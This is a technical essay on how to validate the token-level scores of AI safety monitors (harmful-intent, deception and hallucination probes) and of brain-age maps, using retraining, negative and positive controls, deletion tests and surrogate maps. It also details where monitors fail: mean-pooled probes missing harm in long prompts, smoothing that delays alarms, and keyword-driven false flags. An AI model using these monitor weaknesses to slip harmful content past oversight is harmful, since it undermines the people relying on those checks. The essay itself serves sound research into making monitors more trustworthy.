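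How tightly training constrains a monitor's token scores depends on the number and variety of the texts. For a linear probe, the mean of the token logits equals the logit of the mean activations, so a mean-pooled probe learns only from one average per text. With *N* texts, the data constrain the weights in at most *N* independent directions. The linear probes in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* have about 262,000 parameters on one of the language models, and one of the training sets contains 9,908 texts. At these sizes, most directions in the mean-pooled probe's weight space have no effect on the training loss, but moving the weights in those directions can still change the token scores.

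Something other than the labels must then determine the remaining directions. Many training methods shrink the weights slightly at each step, which tends to remove whatever the data don't support. Repeated runs could therefore agree on the token scores because they all shrink the weights in the same way. That would satisfy claim (a) from the first section, that the pattern recurs after retraining, without showing that the labels determined the pattern.

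Even if there were enough texts to determine every weight, the token scores would still be extrapolations. A token's logit is the text's mean logit plus *w* · (*a*<sub>t</sub> - *ā*), where *ā* is the text's average activation. The second term sums to zero over the text, so it doesn't affect the loss. Statisticians face the same problem when they infer how individuals voted from district totals.

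### Scores as forecasts

A monitor that can stop an answer midway needs a usable score before the text is complete. One option is to skip pooling and train the probe to predict the label of the whole exchange at every token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain the drawback in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Suppose two exchanges start with the same harmless words, but only one later turns harmful. The shared words are then labeled 1 in one exchange and 0 in the other, so the loss is lowest when the probe gives them a probability of 0.5.

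That 0.5 is a correct forecast of how the exchange will turn out, but it does not mean the opening words are half harmful. More generally, the best score for an opening is the share of training exchanges starting with it that became harmful. If 80 percent of the exchanges that begin with a certain chemistry question are harmful, the question gets 0.8 even when it is innocent.

Cunningham and colleagues changed the loss to avoid this. They first average the logits over the latest 16 tokens, giving *m*<sub>t</sub>, and then weight the loss at each position by

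exp(*m*<sub>t</sub>/τ) / Σ exp(*m*/τ)

where the sum runs over all positions in the text and τ is a setting that they leave at 1. A position with an average logit of -4 has about one three-thousandth of the weight of a position at +4. Low scores early in a harmful exchange therefore cost almost nothing. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange is expensive, which suits a system in which one flag blocks the rest of the answer.

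The probe missed the fewest harmful answers when the researchers used both averaging and weighting, and the most when they used neither. However, this experiment measured whether the probe caught an exchange, not whether its score rose at the right word. The loss allows the score to stay low until the harm begins, but also for some time afterwards, as long as it eventually rises.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a related choice for an earlier system, which used a separate classifier model. The prediction at each token combined the ordinary token probability with the highest probability so far, and the balance between the two changed during training. A running maximum can never fall, so if a display shows one, a score that stays high after a peak gives no information about the later text.

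### A penalty for uneven scores

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* traces false alarms to a few high-scoring tokens, often technical terms, that dominate the pooled score. In one example, a novelist asked for help naming fictional diseases and mentioned "Neo-Ebola", and Cunningham and colleagues' type of probe flagged the request as harmful. The training data already included many harmless texts from the same field, so the researchers attribute the problem partly to pooling rules that favour the highest scores.

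Their own probe keeps the 16-token averages and makes two changes. The first is top-*K* pooling, in which *Z* is the mean of the eight highest 16-token averages and the loss depends on *Z*. They describe this as requiring several windows to support an alarm. But the windows overlap, so one extreme logit raises all 16 windows that contain its token by the same amount and can supply all eight of the averages in *Z*. The rule alone can't guarantee that the evidence comes from more than one word.

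The second change is a penalty on the variance of the window scores, applied only to harmless texts. Each window gets a weight *p*<sub>t</sub> = σ(*m*<sub>t</sub>/2), so high-scoring windows count more. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the penalty is

*V* = Σ *p*<sub>t</sub>(*m*<sub>t</sub> - μ)² / Σ *p*<sub>t</sub>, where μ = Σ *p*<sub>t</sub>*m*<sub>t</sub> / Σ *p*<sub>t</sub>

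The total loss for a harmless text is the ordinary loss plus 0.01 × *V*. For window scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, μ is about 1.26 and *V* is about 1.68, so the extra term adds 0.017 to the loss. This is tiny compared with the ordinary loss for a harmless text that the probe scores as harmful, but it matters more for texts that the probe already classifies well. For example, if *Z* is -5, the ordinary loss is only 0.007.

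The researchers report a gain of 35.55 percent in the true positive rate, the share of harmful exchanges caught, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. They also report a gain of 16.80 percent in a second measure, which summarises detection at false positive rates between 0.1 and 10 percent. The first gain is probably in percentage points, because the second is exactly the difference between 82.15 and 65.35 percent in their detailed results.

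The detailed results also separate the two changes. On biology texts with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the second measure rose as follows:

| Probe | Score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' probe | 65.35 |
| The same probe with the variance penalty | 68.99 |
| Top-*K* pooling | 78.83 |
| Top-*K* pooling with the variance penalty | 82.15 |

Most of the gain came from top-*K* pooling. On chemistry texts, the penalty raised the top-*K* score from 80.96 to 81.68, a small difference given standard deviations of more than 2.5 points.

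A more direct test of the diagnosis used 448 harmless prompts that contain alarming biological terms, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typo. All the probes did worse on these prompts. This time the measure was AUROC, the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one. The new probe beat Cunningham and colleagues' type by 1.53 points on Llama and 2.66 on another model, Qwen3, and came second on both. So the new probe is a better detector at low false positive rates, but the evidence that it has stopped reacting to keywords is weaker.

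The researchers also found that the new probe's scores vary less within a text, which they take as a sign that the penalty suppresses sharp spikes. Training with this penalty favours even scores whether or not a text shows sustained harmful intent, so an even score across a passage is no evidence of sustained intent.

The variance also fell in harmful texts, although the penalty did not apply to them. This is expected because the same weights score both kinds of text. Some of the drop could also be a change of scale, since halving every logit cuts the variance to a quarter without changing the order of the scores. Comparing the two probes' patterns would first require putting their scores on a common scale.

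Rearranging the window scores leaves *V* unchanged, although the researchers describe the penalty as promoting agreement between neighbouring tokens. The penalty flattens the scores overall and does nothing specific to gather them into one continuous passage. The overlap between windows is a more direct reason for neighbouring scores to agree.

### Correlation from smoothing

The first section noted that moving averages of pure noise are correlated. For the 16-token average, the exact amount is easy to calculate. If the raw logits are independent with variance *s*², the average has variance *s*²/16. Two averages whose windows end *k* tokens apart share 16 - *k* logits, so their covariance is (16 - *k*)*s*²/256. Dividing one by the other gives

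correlation at distance *k* = 1 - *k*/16

for distances up to 16, and zero beyond. Even scores eight tokens apart correlate at 0.5. A plot of pure noise would show gentle hills about as wide as a sentence.

In use, both probes replace or supplement this average with an exponential moving average, which needs less memory because the system stores only one number. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, each new score is 0.1 times the latest input plus 0.9 times the previous score. If a single logit is 20 above its surroundings, it makes the smoothed score 2 higher at that token, 1.8 higher at the next and 1.62 higher at the one after. This increase falls by half after about seven tokens and by 90 percent after about 22. If the inputs are independent, the correlation between scores *k* tokens apart is 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>, or about 0.35 at a distance of ten.

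The scores spread only to the right, so words that follow an alarming term take on its colour. The peak can also move. The formula in the main text applies the moving average to scores that are already 16-token averages, whereas the appendix with the token-level examples applies it to raw logits. Under the main formula, the spike of 20 produces a maximum of only about 1.0, 15 tokens after the word that caused it.

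### Do the colours mark the harmful words?

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Safety From Within* that SIREN, a classifier trained on whole texts to detect harmful content, can score single tokens without further training. SIREN selects activations from all layers of a language model, averages them over the text and passes the averages to a small neural network. It detects harmful texts well. On one model, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 86.7, against 83.4 for a specialised safety model of the same size.

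Jiao and colleagues score single tokens by removing the averaging step and running the same network on each token's activations. They argue that the classifier already works on an average of token-level safety signals. That argument would hold for a linear classifier, but SIREN's final network is nonlinear, so its output for an average need not equal the average of its outputs. Suppose it responds only when a particular activation is between 1 and 3. If that activation is 0 for one token and 4 for another, the network responds to their average of 2 but to neither token alone. Single-token activations also vary much more than averages over whole texts, so the network scores inputs unlike those it trained on.

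Jiao and colleagues' evidence for the token scores is a word cloud of the 250 safest and 250 most harmful tokens in the test data. A word cloud can show that the extreme tokens look plausible, but a detector of alarming words would produce an equally convincing one. They do not compare the single-token scores with human annotations of harmful words.

The researchers do have annotations for a different kind of score, which SIREN uses for streaming. It averages the activations of all tokens so far, so the colour at a token describes the whole text up to that point. The researchers tested these scores on reasoning traces (a model's written thinking before its answer) in which people had marked the unsafe span. SIREN caught more of the unsafe traces than a specialised streaming monitor, both at the end of the span and up to 256 tokens later. However, the test measured only recall on unsafe traces,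 and a monitor that flagged every trace from the first token would have had perfect recall.

An average over all token scores so far also responds more slowly as the text grows. If a linear probe gives 300 harmless tokens a logit of -1 each and then gives every harmful token a logit of 2, the average needs 150 harmful tokens to reach zero. After 30 harmless tokens, it would need only 15.

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) use linear probes for 55 kinds of harm to colour individual words. Words such as "weapons" and "attack" score highly in their heatmaps, but so do many irrelevant ones. For the "Weapon" category at one layer, "the" scored 0.94, higher than "terrorism" at 0.88. The top-ten lists for "Weapon" and "Data Theft", taken from different layers, share nine words, including "Halifax" and "spokesman". Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the scores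 don't always match harmfulness.

The heatmaps make the pattern look clearer than it is. Shah and colleagues rescale the scores within each prompt and layer so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Scores of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 become 0, 0.5 and 1, so even a harmless prompt gets a bright red word. They also chose the prompts for one set of heatmaps because those prompts contained words that the probes had already scored highly, so those heatmaps should be expected to highlight such words.

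Bajwa and Poesio state that mean pooling allows heatmaps of token scores, and their interface lets users colour a conversation with any of their probes. For a linear mean-pooled probe, the text score is exactly the average of the token scores. The heatmap therefore correctly shows how the probe reached its result, but the coloured words may not be why the text has the property.

In each training pair in their deception data, the assistant starts the same true sentence, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". Only the system prompt differs, telling the assistant to be either honest or deceptive. The probe scores only the assistant's words, yet on held-out pairs its mean-pooled versions separated the two classes perfectly. The text that makes one version deceptive lies entirely outside the coloured part, so the colours must reflect context carried forward in the activations, as Bajwa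 and Poesio point out. The scores contain real information about the input, but claim (d), that the pattern marks the place that causes the property, does not hold here.

### When the location matters

Many monitors only have to flag a whole text, so it may not matter which words score highly. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* proposes using probes, which take little compute, as a first filter that sends uncertain cases to a larger model. In Cunningham and colleagues' production system, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second classifier, and the final system flagged 0.05 percent. If the second stage examines the whole exchange, developers can judge the filter by its misses and false alarms, without checking which words it scored highly.

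This defence is sound as long as the test texts resemble the texts in use. The mean-pooled probe that missed nearly all harmful requests in long prompts missed only 13.69 percent in short ones. A probe that depends on vocabulary can also do well until it is run on many harmless texts with the same vocabulary. Wrong token scores can then cause false alarms, even if nobody looks at the tokens.

The defence fails when a human reviewer sees highlighted passages. A reviewer who checks only the highlighted words may dismiss a correct alarm because those words are harmless, or miss a harmful passage that isn't highlighted. With the double smoothing described above, the word with the brightest highlight could be 15 tokens away from the one that raised the score. Showing the reviewer the whole text without highlights would avoid the problem, but the reviewer would have more to read.

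It also fails when the monitor stops an answer midway, because the alarm's timing then determines what the user sees. Suppose the logits jump from -2 to 2 at the first harmful token and stay there, and the system stops the answer when the smoothed score reaches zero. An exponential average with weight 0.1 reaches zero at the seventh harmful token. If its inputs are 16-token averages, it reaches zero at the sixteenth. That delay may be harmless in a long set of instructions, but not when the dangerous part is a single number.

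Results for whole texts can't show such delays. In their comparison of probes, Cunningham and colleagues counted a harmful answer as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, and they note that this may underestimate how often harmful content gets through. Measuring the delay requires answers in which people have marked where the harm begins, and harmless answers to check how often the monitor stops one by mistake.

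## Retraining without the suspected choice, and planting a known signal

Label noise, pooling rules and smoothing can each produce a pattern in local scores. The most direct way to check whether one of them did so in a particular system is to retrain it. The simplest version changes only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

### Agreement between seeds

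Networks that do equally well on ordinary test data can behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed this for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, where changing an arbitrary choice such as the seed changed how a model did on stress tests. Safety measurements can also vary between copies of a model trained on the same data with the same settings. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes training five such copies of each model. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

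To measure agreement between maps, train *k* networks with different seeds and run them all on the same new inputs. Then correlate every pair of maps across voxels or tokens and average the results, which gives *r*. Suppose each map is the sum of a pattern that all runs share and a pattern peculiar to the run, and scale the maps to have a variance of 1. The shared pattern then has variance *r* and the peculiar one 1 - *r*. Averaging *k* maps leaves the shared pattern alone and divides the other variance by *k*, so the shared pattern's part of the variance is

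*r* / (*r* + (1 - *r*)/*k*) = *kr* / (1 + (*k* - 1)*r*)

This is the reliability of the average, which is also the correlation to expect between this average and the average of *k* further runs. If *r* is 0.3, a single map mostly reflects chance features of its run, but the average of ten runs has a reliability of 3/3.7, or about 0.81.

| Pairwise correlation *r* | 1 run | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs |
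|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Averaging over seeds also helps. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases in language models fine-tuned with three seeds. Single runs varied, but the averages correlated strongly with the scores of the original fine-tuned model.

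The inputs have to stay the same, or *r* will mix differences between models with differences between test sets. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examined the stability of models' feature importance rankings. It found that 37 percent of feature pairs had an unstable order when each model had its own test set, compared with 23 percent when 50 models shared one fixed test set.

A high *r* can also easily arise without any agreement about location. If someone correlates token scores across a mix of harmful and harmless texts, two probes will agree well because both score the harmful texts higher. Subtracting each text's mean score first removes this effect. For brain maps, the equivalent is to subtract each person's average predicted age.

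Mean-pooled linear probes can agree almost perfectly just because every run shrinks their weights in the same way, so retraining them on different samples of texts is more informative.

Agreement between training runs also depends on the level of detail being compared. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compared explanations of a route-planning network across four seeds. The most important location was the same in two runs only about half the time, but the most important family of features was the same in about 63 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the network. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) similarly found stable correlations between image regions, even though the pixel maps can change with the seed.

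The same is true of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8 percent of the directions in a dictionary of 512 had a match in a dictionary trained with another seed, compared with 54.5 percent for a dictionary of 32,768. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that unstable directions reflect low-dimensional structure that does recur, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. A direction without a match is therefore not necessarily noise, and *r* should be computed at the scale of the claim. For a claim about sentences, this means averaging the scores within each sentence first.

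A low *r* is a good reason to distrust a single map, but a high *r* is much weaker evidence in its favour, because all the runs share the same loss, architecture and training data, and an artifact of any of these will recur. Averaging the runs makes such an artifact clearer. If half of the shared variance is real and half is an unrelated artifact, the average map's reliability approaches 1 as runs are added, but its correlation with the real pattern never exceeds √0.5, or about 0.71.

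### Changing one training choice

One way to expose a shared artifact is to train several networks with the suspected choice and several without it, keeping everything else the same. If the choice has no effect on the map, two maps from different groups should match as closely as two from the same group.

Suppose the average correlation is 0.3 within each group and 0.12 between groups. Dividing 0.12 by √(0.3 × 0.3) corrects for the noise of single runs and gives 0.4. The two training methods therefore produce underlying patterns that correlate at only 0.4, which would be a large effect.

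A p-value comes from reshuffling which runs belong to which group, using the within-group correlation minus the between-group correlation as the test statistic. The test needs a minimum number of runs because the number of possible splits limits how small *p* can be. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 10 ways, so *p* cannot fall below 0.1. Four runs per group give 35 ways and a minimum of about 0.03, and five give 126 ways and a minimum of about 0.008.

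For the brain-age network of Gianchandani and colleagues, this would mean training five networks with label noise and five without. A third group with noise of up to four years would make the test more specific. If noise of up to two years lets weak quirks of the network persist within that range, noise of up to four years should allow larger regional differences.

In *Simple Baselines for Fetal Brain Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assumed that this noise improves the maps. They trained a similar network on fetal scans, with noise of up to two days. They corrected the whole-brain age for the pull towards the middle of the training ages, but left the voxel ages uncorrected because they expected the noise to reduce that pull. That seems doubtful, because symmetric noise leaves the best prediction for an uninformative region near the middle. Training without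 the noise and checking how steeply the voxel ages rise with true age would show whether the noise reduces the pull.

Smoothing is easier to test when it happens only at the output, because the model doesn't need retraining. An analyst can recompute the token scores with windows of 1, 4 and 16 tokens. If the peaks in the plot widen in step with the window, the smoothing determines their width.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, give a good example of how to compare the effect of a training choice with the remaining spread. They trained 2,000 probes to detect deception in a language model, varying four choices, and calculated how much of the variance in detection performance each choice explained. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions in the training data explained 70.6 percent, the layer 2.7 percent, the set of training facts 2.5 percent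 and the choice of tokens 0.6 percent, leaving 23.6 percent unexplained. On a larger model, the instructions again explained about 71 percent.

The choice of tokens could still affect a heatmap substantially. Natarajan and colleagues measured how well the probes classified whole responses, and probes that do this equally well can score different tokens highly. The percentages also depend on which options are compared, since adding a few bad instructions would increase the share that instructions explain. The same analysis would work with token scores as the outcome.

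### Training on data with nothing local to find

A negative control is a case built so that the effect is absent. Any local pattern that appears there must come from the rest of the pipeline.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, combined a negative control with controlled retraining. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the same photos. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it did not predict the animal. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks per version, using five seeds and five data splits.

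They first checked that retraining had changed what the networks used. The networks trained with the informative watermark had an AUROC of 0.92 on similar photos but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, so they had relied on the watermark. Without this check, an unchanged map could mean that the networks had all learned the same thing.

Clark and colleagues then produced saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of the input matters to a model's output. With all five methods they tried, the watermarked area got roughly twice the average importance when a watermark was present, and about the average when it was not. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2 to 3 percent. The watermark got the most importance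 in networks trained without watermarks.

The saliency maps would have highlighted the watermark even if it had not been a shortcut. In the first group it was one, so anyone who saw only that group's maps would probably have taken them as proof that saliency maps reveal a network's shortcuts.

A negative control for brain-age maps is harder to design. If ages are shuffled among people, the network can't learn to predict age and will give roughly the same middling age everywhere. The control would then miss differences that arise because some regions reveal age more clearly than others, which is one of the main suspected causes of artifacts. A better control keeps a signal but spreads it evenly across the brain. For example, one could take scans of people of about the same age, give each person a made-up age, and brighten the whole brain in proportion to it, after any step that standardises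 brightness. The real effect is then identical in every voxel, so regional differences in the network's average predictions must come from the pipeline or from how easily the signal can be read against each region's anatomy.

For text, Natarajan and colleagues' training data come close to such a control. Only the instruction differs and the assistant's words stay the same, as in Bajwa and Poesio's deception data. The probe also never receives the last five tokens, so its input might be "The blue whale is the" without the answer. If a heatmap of those words still has peaks, similar peaks at similar positions in a real conversation would be poor evidence that the deception happens there.

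We can then average the control maps over seeds and correlate the average with the real map. If the correlation is 0.8, a pipeline with nothing local to find can account for 0.8², or 64 percent, of the real map's variance. The other 36 percent may be real, but could also include noise and artifacts that the control didn't reproduce.

### Planting a change in a scan

A positive control tests for the opposite failure, where the map misses a local signal. The researcher adds a signal of known location and size and measures how well the scores recover it.

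Several tools can do this for brain scans. *Synthetic Atrophy for Longitudinal Cortical Surface Analyses* presents a way to simulate local tissue loss in the cortex. *Simulating Longitudinal Brain MRIs with Known Volume Changes* adds realistic variation in image brightness to prescribed volume changes, which matters because two real scans of one person never have exactly the same brightness. *Evaluation of pseudo-healthy image reconstruction for anomaly detection with deep generative models* (2024) uses PET scans that show how much sugar brain tissue takes up. The researchers dimmed areas associated with Alzheimer's disease by set amounts in scans of healthy people, after blurring the edges so that the change looked natural.

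Each altered scan then has an unaltered version. If a network predicts an age for every voxel of both, subtracting one map from the other cancels any fixed pattern that training left in the network and leaves the response to the planted change. If shrinking the hippocampus raises its predicted age by four years and that of the rest of the brain by one, the map locates the change, though imperfectly. A network with a receptive field 23 voxels wide, such as Popescu and colleagues', should show some response up to 11 voxels outside the altered tissue.

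Planting an equal change in each region in turn would also show whether the network is equally sensitive to all of them. This would be useful for disease maps, where a more sensitive region can look more diseased. However, a good response to planted changes does not show that the pattern in an unaltered scan is real, because comparing the outputs with and without the planted change isolates the response by cancelling out everything else, including that pattern.

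Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, changed the labels but not the scans. They used about 45,000 scans labelled with measurements such as caudate volume. A network can predict such a volume from other parts of the brain, because the sizes of brain structures are correlated. They therefore subtracted the part of each measurement that could be predicted from measurements of other structures, and trained networks to predict the remainder. When they removed the target structure from the scans, the networks' R² fell to about zero, so the signal was in that structure.

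They then tested methods for making saliency maps. GradCAM, one of the most common in brain imaging, often missed the right structure. Layer-wise relevance propagation, also common, highlighted large areas unrelated to the target. SmoothGrad, a simpler method that averages over many slightly noisy copies of the scan, was consistently accurate. The ranking was roughly reversed on ordinary photographs, so a method that works on one kind of image may fail on another.

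The same corrected labels would make a good test for voxel-level networks. If every voxel's target is the person's corrected caudate volume, only voxels with the caudate in their receptive field can predict it. The other voxels should predict close to the average volume for everyone. The width of the accurate zone would show the map's true resolution.

Earlier work planted features in images for the same purpose. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) added blurring, noise and watermarks to bird photos, and *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) used simulated images to control what a model relies on. *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification* added artificial lesions to scans of 1,007 healthy adults.

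*AttributionLab* (2023) objects that the network in such tests may not use the planted feature, in which case a map that ignores the feature is correct. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) answers this for shapes planted on busy backgrounds by noting that the models were about 99 percent accurate, which they could hardly be without using the shapes. Siegel and colleagues' answer is stronger, because the accuracy disappeared when they removed the signal.

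### Planted passages and labelled tokens

In text, the corresponding test inserts a harmful passage at a random place in a harmless document. A second copy of the document should get a harmless passage of the same length and topic at the same place, because any insertion creates an abrupt change that a monitor may react to. If the passage makes up 50 of the document's 1,000 tokens, the highest score will fall inside it 5 percent of the time by chance. The test can also measure how many tokens pass before the score crosses the alarm threshold, and how long the score stays high after the passage ends.

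People or stronger models can also label the tokens of natural text. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did this for hallucinations, false details that a language model makes up, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for each name, date, citation or similar detail in a response and label it as supported or not, then trained probes on these labels.

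The table shows AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B. The first three rows are for classifying single details, and the last is for classifying whole solutions. Semantic entropy is an older method that samples several continuations and measures how much their meanings differ. The LoRA probe also trains small additions to the language model's weights.

| Test data | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
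|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

These are good results, but the LoRA probe missed more than a quarter of the made-up details in long factual answers at a false positive rate of 10 percent. The mathematics result is the most surprising because the probes' training data contained no mathematics problems.

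Obeso and colleagues checked their labels by having a model rephrase Wikipedia passages and insert 904 factual errors. The labelling system caught 729 of the errors (80.6 percent) and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged details. Even a perfect probe would therefore seem to make many mistakes when scored against such labels.

Even token labels don't specify which token within a detail should score highest. The loss initially applies to every token, then shifts during training towards only the highest score in each labelled span. In "born in 2002", the highest score may end up on the last digits, which is sensible, but the evaluation doesn't test its position because it also takes the highest score in the span.

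The probes transferred well between language models. When tested on another model's text, a probe typically had an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of its result on its own model's text. Transfer between kinds of text was less even. Probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 of trivia-trained probes when tested on trivia, but trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 below those trained on long answers when tested on long answers, regardless of how much trivia they were trained on.

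A trivia answer has one labelled detail, so training on trivia resembles training on whole-text labels. But the texts also differ in length and style, so the gap of 0.10 can't be attributed to the labels. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison of classifiers trained to find medical tokens, using labels for single tokens, sentences or whole documents. In the last two cases, each token took the label of its sentence or document. The classifiers trained on these coarser labels were only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens.

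This is encouraging for monitors trained on whole-text labels, but medicine is a favourable case. Most of a medical paper is about medicine, so the document's label is right for much of its text. If a long conversation is harmless except for one request, a "harmful" label for the whole conversation is wrong for most of its text. In Alfano and colleagues' comparison of cyber-misuse probes, finer labels located the harm better.

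Some methods use assumptions in place of missing token labels. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) assumes that only a few tokens reveal a hallucination, trains on the highest-scoring ones, and encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar scores. A few smooth peaks in the method's output are therefore not evidence that hallucinations are concentrated in a few places.

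Whatever labels it uses, the evaluation needs to measure location. *SIRIN* (2026) compares a probe with a trained language-model judge. Their character-level AUROCs were almost the same, at 76.0 percent for the probe and 75.8 percent for the judge, but the judge marked the hallucinated passages more precisely. Its overlap score, the number of characters in both the marked and true passages divided by the number in either, was 69.3 percent, against 59.6 percent for the probe.

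### Are planted signals too easy?

Planted signals tend to be easier to find than natural ones. A watermark, for example, is bright and has sharp edges. Clark and colleagues warn that saliency methods may have looked good in earlier studies because the informative features there also stood out. Obeso and colleagues expect their labelling system to do worse on natural hallucinations than on altered Wikipedia facts, which are easy to look up. A passage about explosives in the middle of a recipe is much easier to spot than a request that becomes harmful over several turns.

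The objection matters more when a map finds the planted signal than when it misses it. A map that misses an obvious planted signal is unlikely to find a subtle natural one. If the map does find it, the researcher still has to show that the result carries over to natural signals, for example by planting weaker and weaker signals until the map misses them. If a brain-age map responds only after 10 percent tissue loss and the disease causes 3 percent, the test shows that the map isn't sensitive enough for that disease, even though the damage was artificial.

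Real abnormalities with known locations are a useful complement to planted signals. *A Principled Approach to Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) scored lesion size and position separately on real brain scans. The rank correlation between estimated and true size reached 0.735 on one set of tumour scans. Changes from brain ageing can't be outlined the way lesions can, so planted changes will probably remain the main option there.

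### Deleting the highlighted part

A deletion test removes the highlighted words or tissue and measures how much the model's output changes. The change means little by itself, because removing anything may have an effect. It should be compared with the change from removing another part of the same length and similar content. Technical terms should be compared with other technical terms, since deleting "the" would rarely matter.

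One matched deletion is not enough. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a test that compared the effect of disabling selected components of a language model with that of disabling randomly chosen ones. For one model, the first random choice gave a result of 36 percent, but eight further random choices averaged 8 percent. If the highlighted part has a larger effect than all 19 of 19 matched deletions, the Monte Carlo formula gives a *p* of 1/20, or 0.05.

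For some monitors, testing a highlighted token by removing it is circular. If a probe averages four token logits of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 1. Removing the first token lowers the mean to 0, while removing any other raises it to 1.33. The highlighted token passes the test even if the 4 was noise, because it was selected for its high score. In practice, removing a token would also change later activations, but the problem remains. It helps to measure the effect with something other than the probe that did the highlighting, such as human judgement or a second probe trained on different texts.

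A small effect from removing a region doesn't prove that the network ignores it. If a person's age can be predicted from either the hippocampus or the ventricles, a network may use both, and removing either will change the prediction only a little. Siegel and colleagues avoided this problem by constructing labels that only one structure could predict.

Deletion also produces unnatural inputs. A hole in a brain scan or a sentence with its object missing may change the output just because the training data contained nothing like it. It is usually better to replace the part with something plausible, such as tissue from a healthy person of the same age or a harmless sentence of similar length.

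### Cost

Planting and deletion only require running the existing model on new inputs, so starting with them takes the least computation. Retraining takes more, since five runs with a suspected choice, five without and five for a negative control make 15 training runs. Siegel and colleagues say that the computation required kept them from testing a wider range of architectures and scans.

Linear probes are easier to retrain than most models because the language model stays fixed. Researchers can store its activations once and reuse them for every seed and pooling rule, which makes training thousands of probes practical. LoRA probes lack this advantage because training them changes the activations.

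For text, labelling can cost more than computing. Obeso and colleagues describe their web-search labelling as expensive, but found that it need not be repeated for every model. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B as when trained on Mistral's own, with AUROC differing by at most 0.02.

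## Building surrogate brain maps that keep the original's smoothness

Even if a model's map recurs after retraining and responds correctly to planted signals, a researcher may still want to know whether it matches another map, such as cortical thickness or gene activity, more closely than expected by chance. Shuffling the map's values would destroy its smoothness, so researchers instead generate surrogate maps that keep properties such as smoothness but break the alignment with other maps. They then correlate many surrogates with the second map to see how often unrelated, equally smooth maps match it as well as the original does.

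### One correlation, two p-values

Burt, Helmer and colleagues (2020), in *Generative modeling of brain maps with spatial autocorrelation*, give an example in which the choice of null model reverses the conclusion. They compared two maps of the left cortex, divided into 180 regions called parcels. One map shows the main pattern of variation in gene activity, and the other shows each parcel's distance from the primary visual area, V1. The two maps have a correlation of -0.43.

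An ordinary significance test gives *p* = 2.3 × 10<sup>-9</sup>, and plain shuffling seems to confirm that the correlation is significant. Correlations with shuffled maps have a standard deviation of 1/√179, or about 0.07, so the observed correlation is almost six standard deviations from zero. With 10,000 shuffled maps, Burt and colleagues report *p* < 0.0001, the lowest value the Monte Carlo formula allows.

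They then made 10,000 surrogates of the distance map that were as smooth as the original. This time *p* was 0.25, so about 2,500 surrogates matched the gene map at least as strongly as the real distance map did.

We can estimate the spread of the null correlations from this p-value. If they follow a bell curve and the test is two-sided, their standard deviation is about 0.43/1.15, or 0.37. Eight independent values would produce roughly the same spread, so these 180 parcels provide about as much evidence as eight independent measurements.

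A distance map is unusually smooth, so this is a severe case. Burt and colleagues also tested whether an MRI measure related to myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres, is higher in sensory areas than in association areas. The difference remained significant under the stricter surrogate test, though the p-value rose from below 0.0001 with shuffling to 0.01 with surrogates.

A finer grid doesn't solve the problem. In simulations that held correlation and smoothness fixed, adding grid points lowered the ordinary and shuffled p-values, while the surrogate p-value stayed about the same.

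### Moran's *I* and the variogram

To match a map's smoothness, we first have to measure it. Moran's *I* gives a single number:

*I* = (*N*/*W*) × Σ *w*<sub>ij</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub> - *x̄*)(*x*<sub>j</sub> - *x̄*) / Σ(*x*<sub>i</sub> - *x̄*)²

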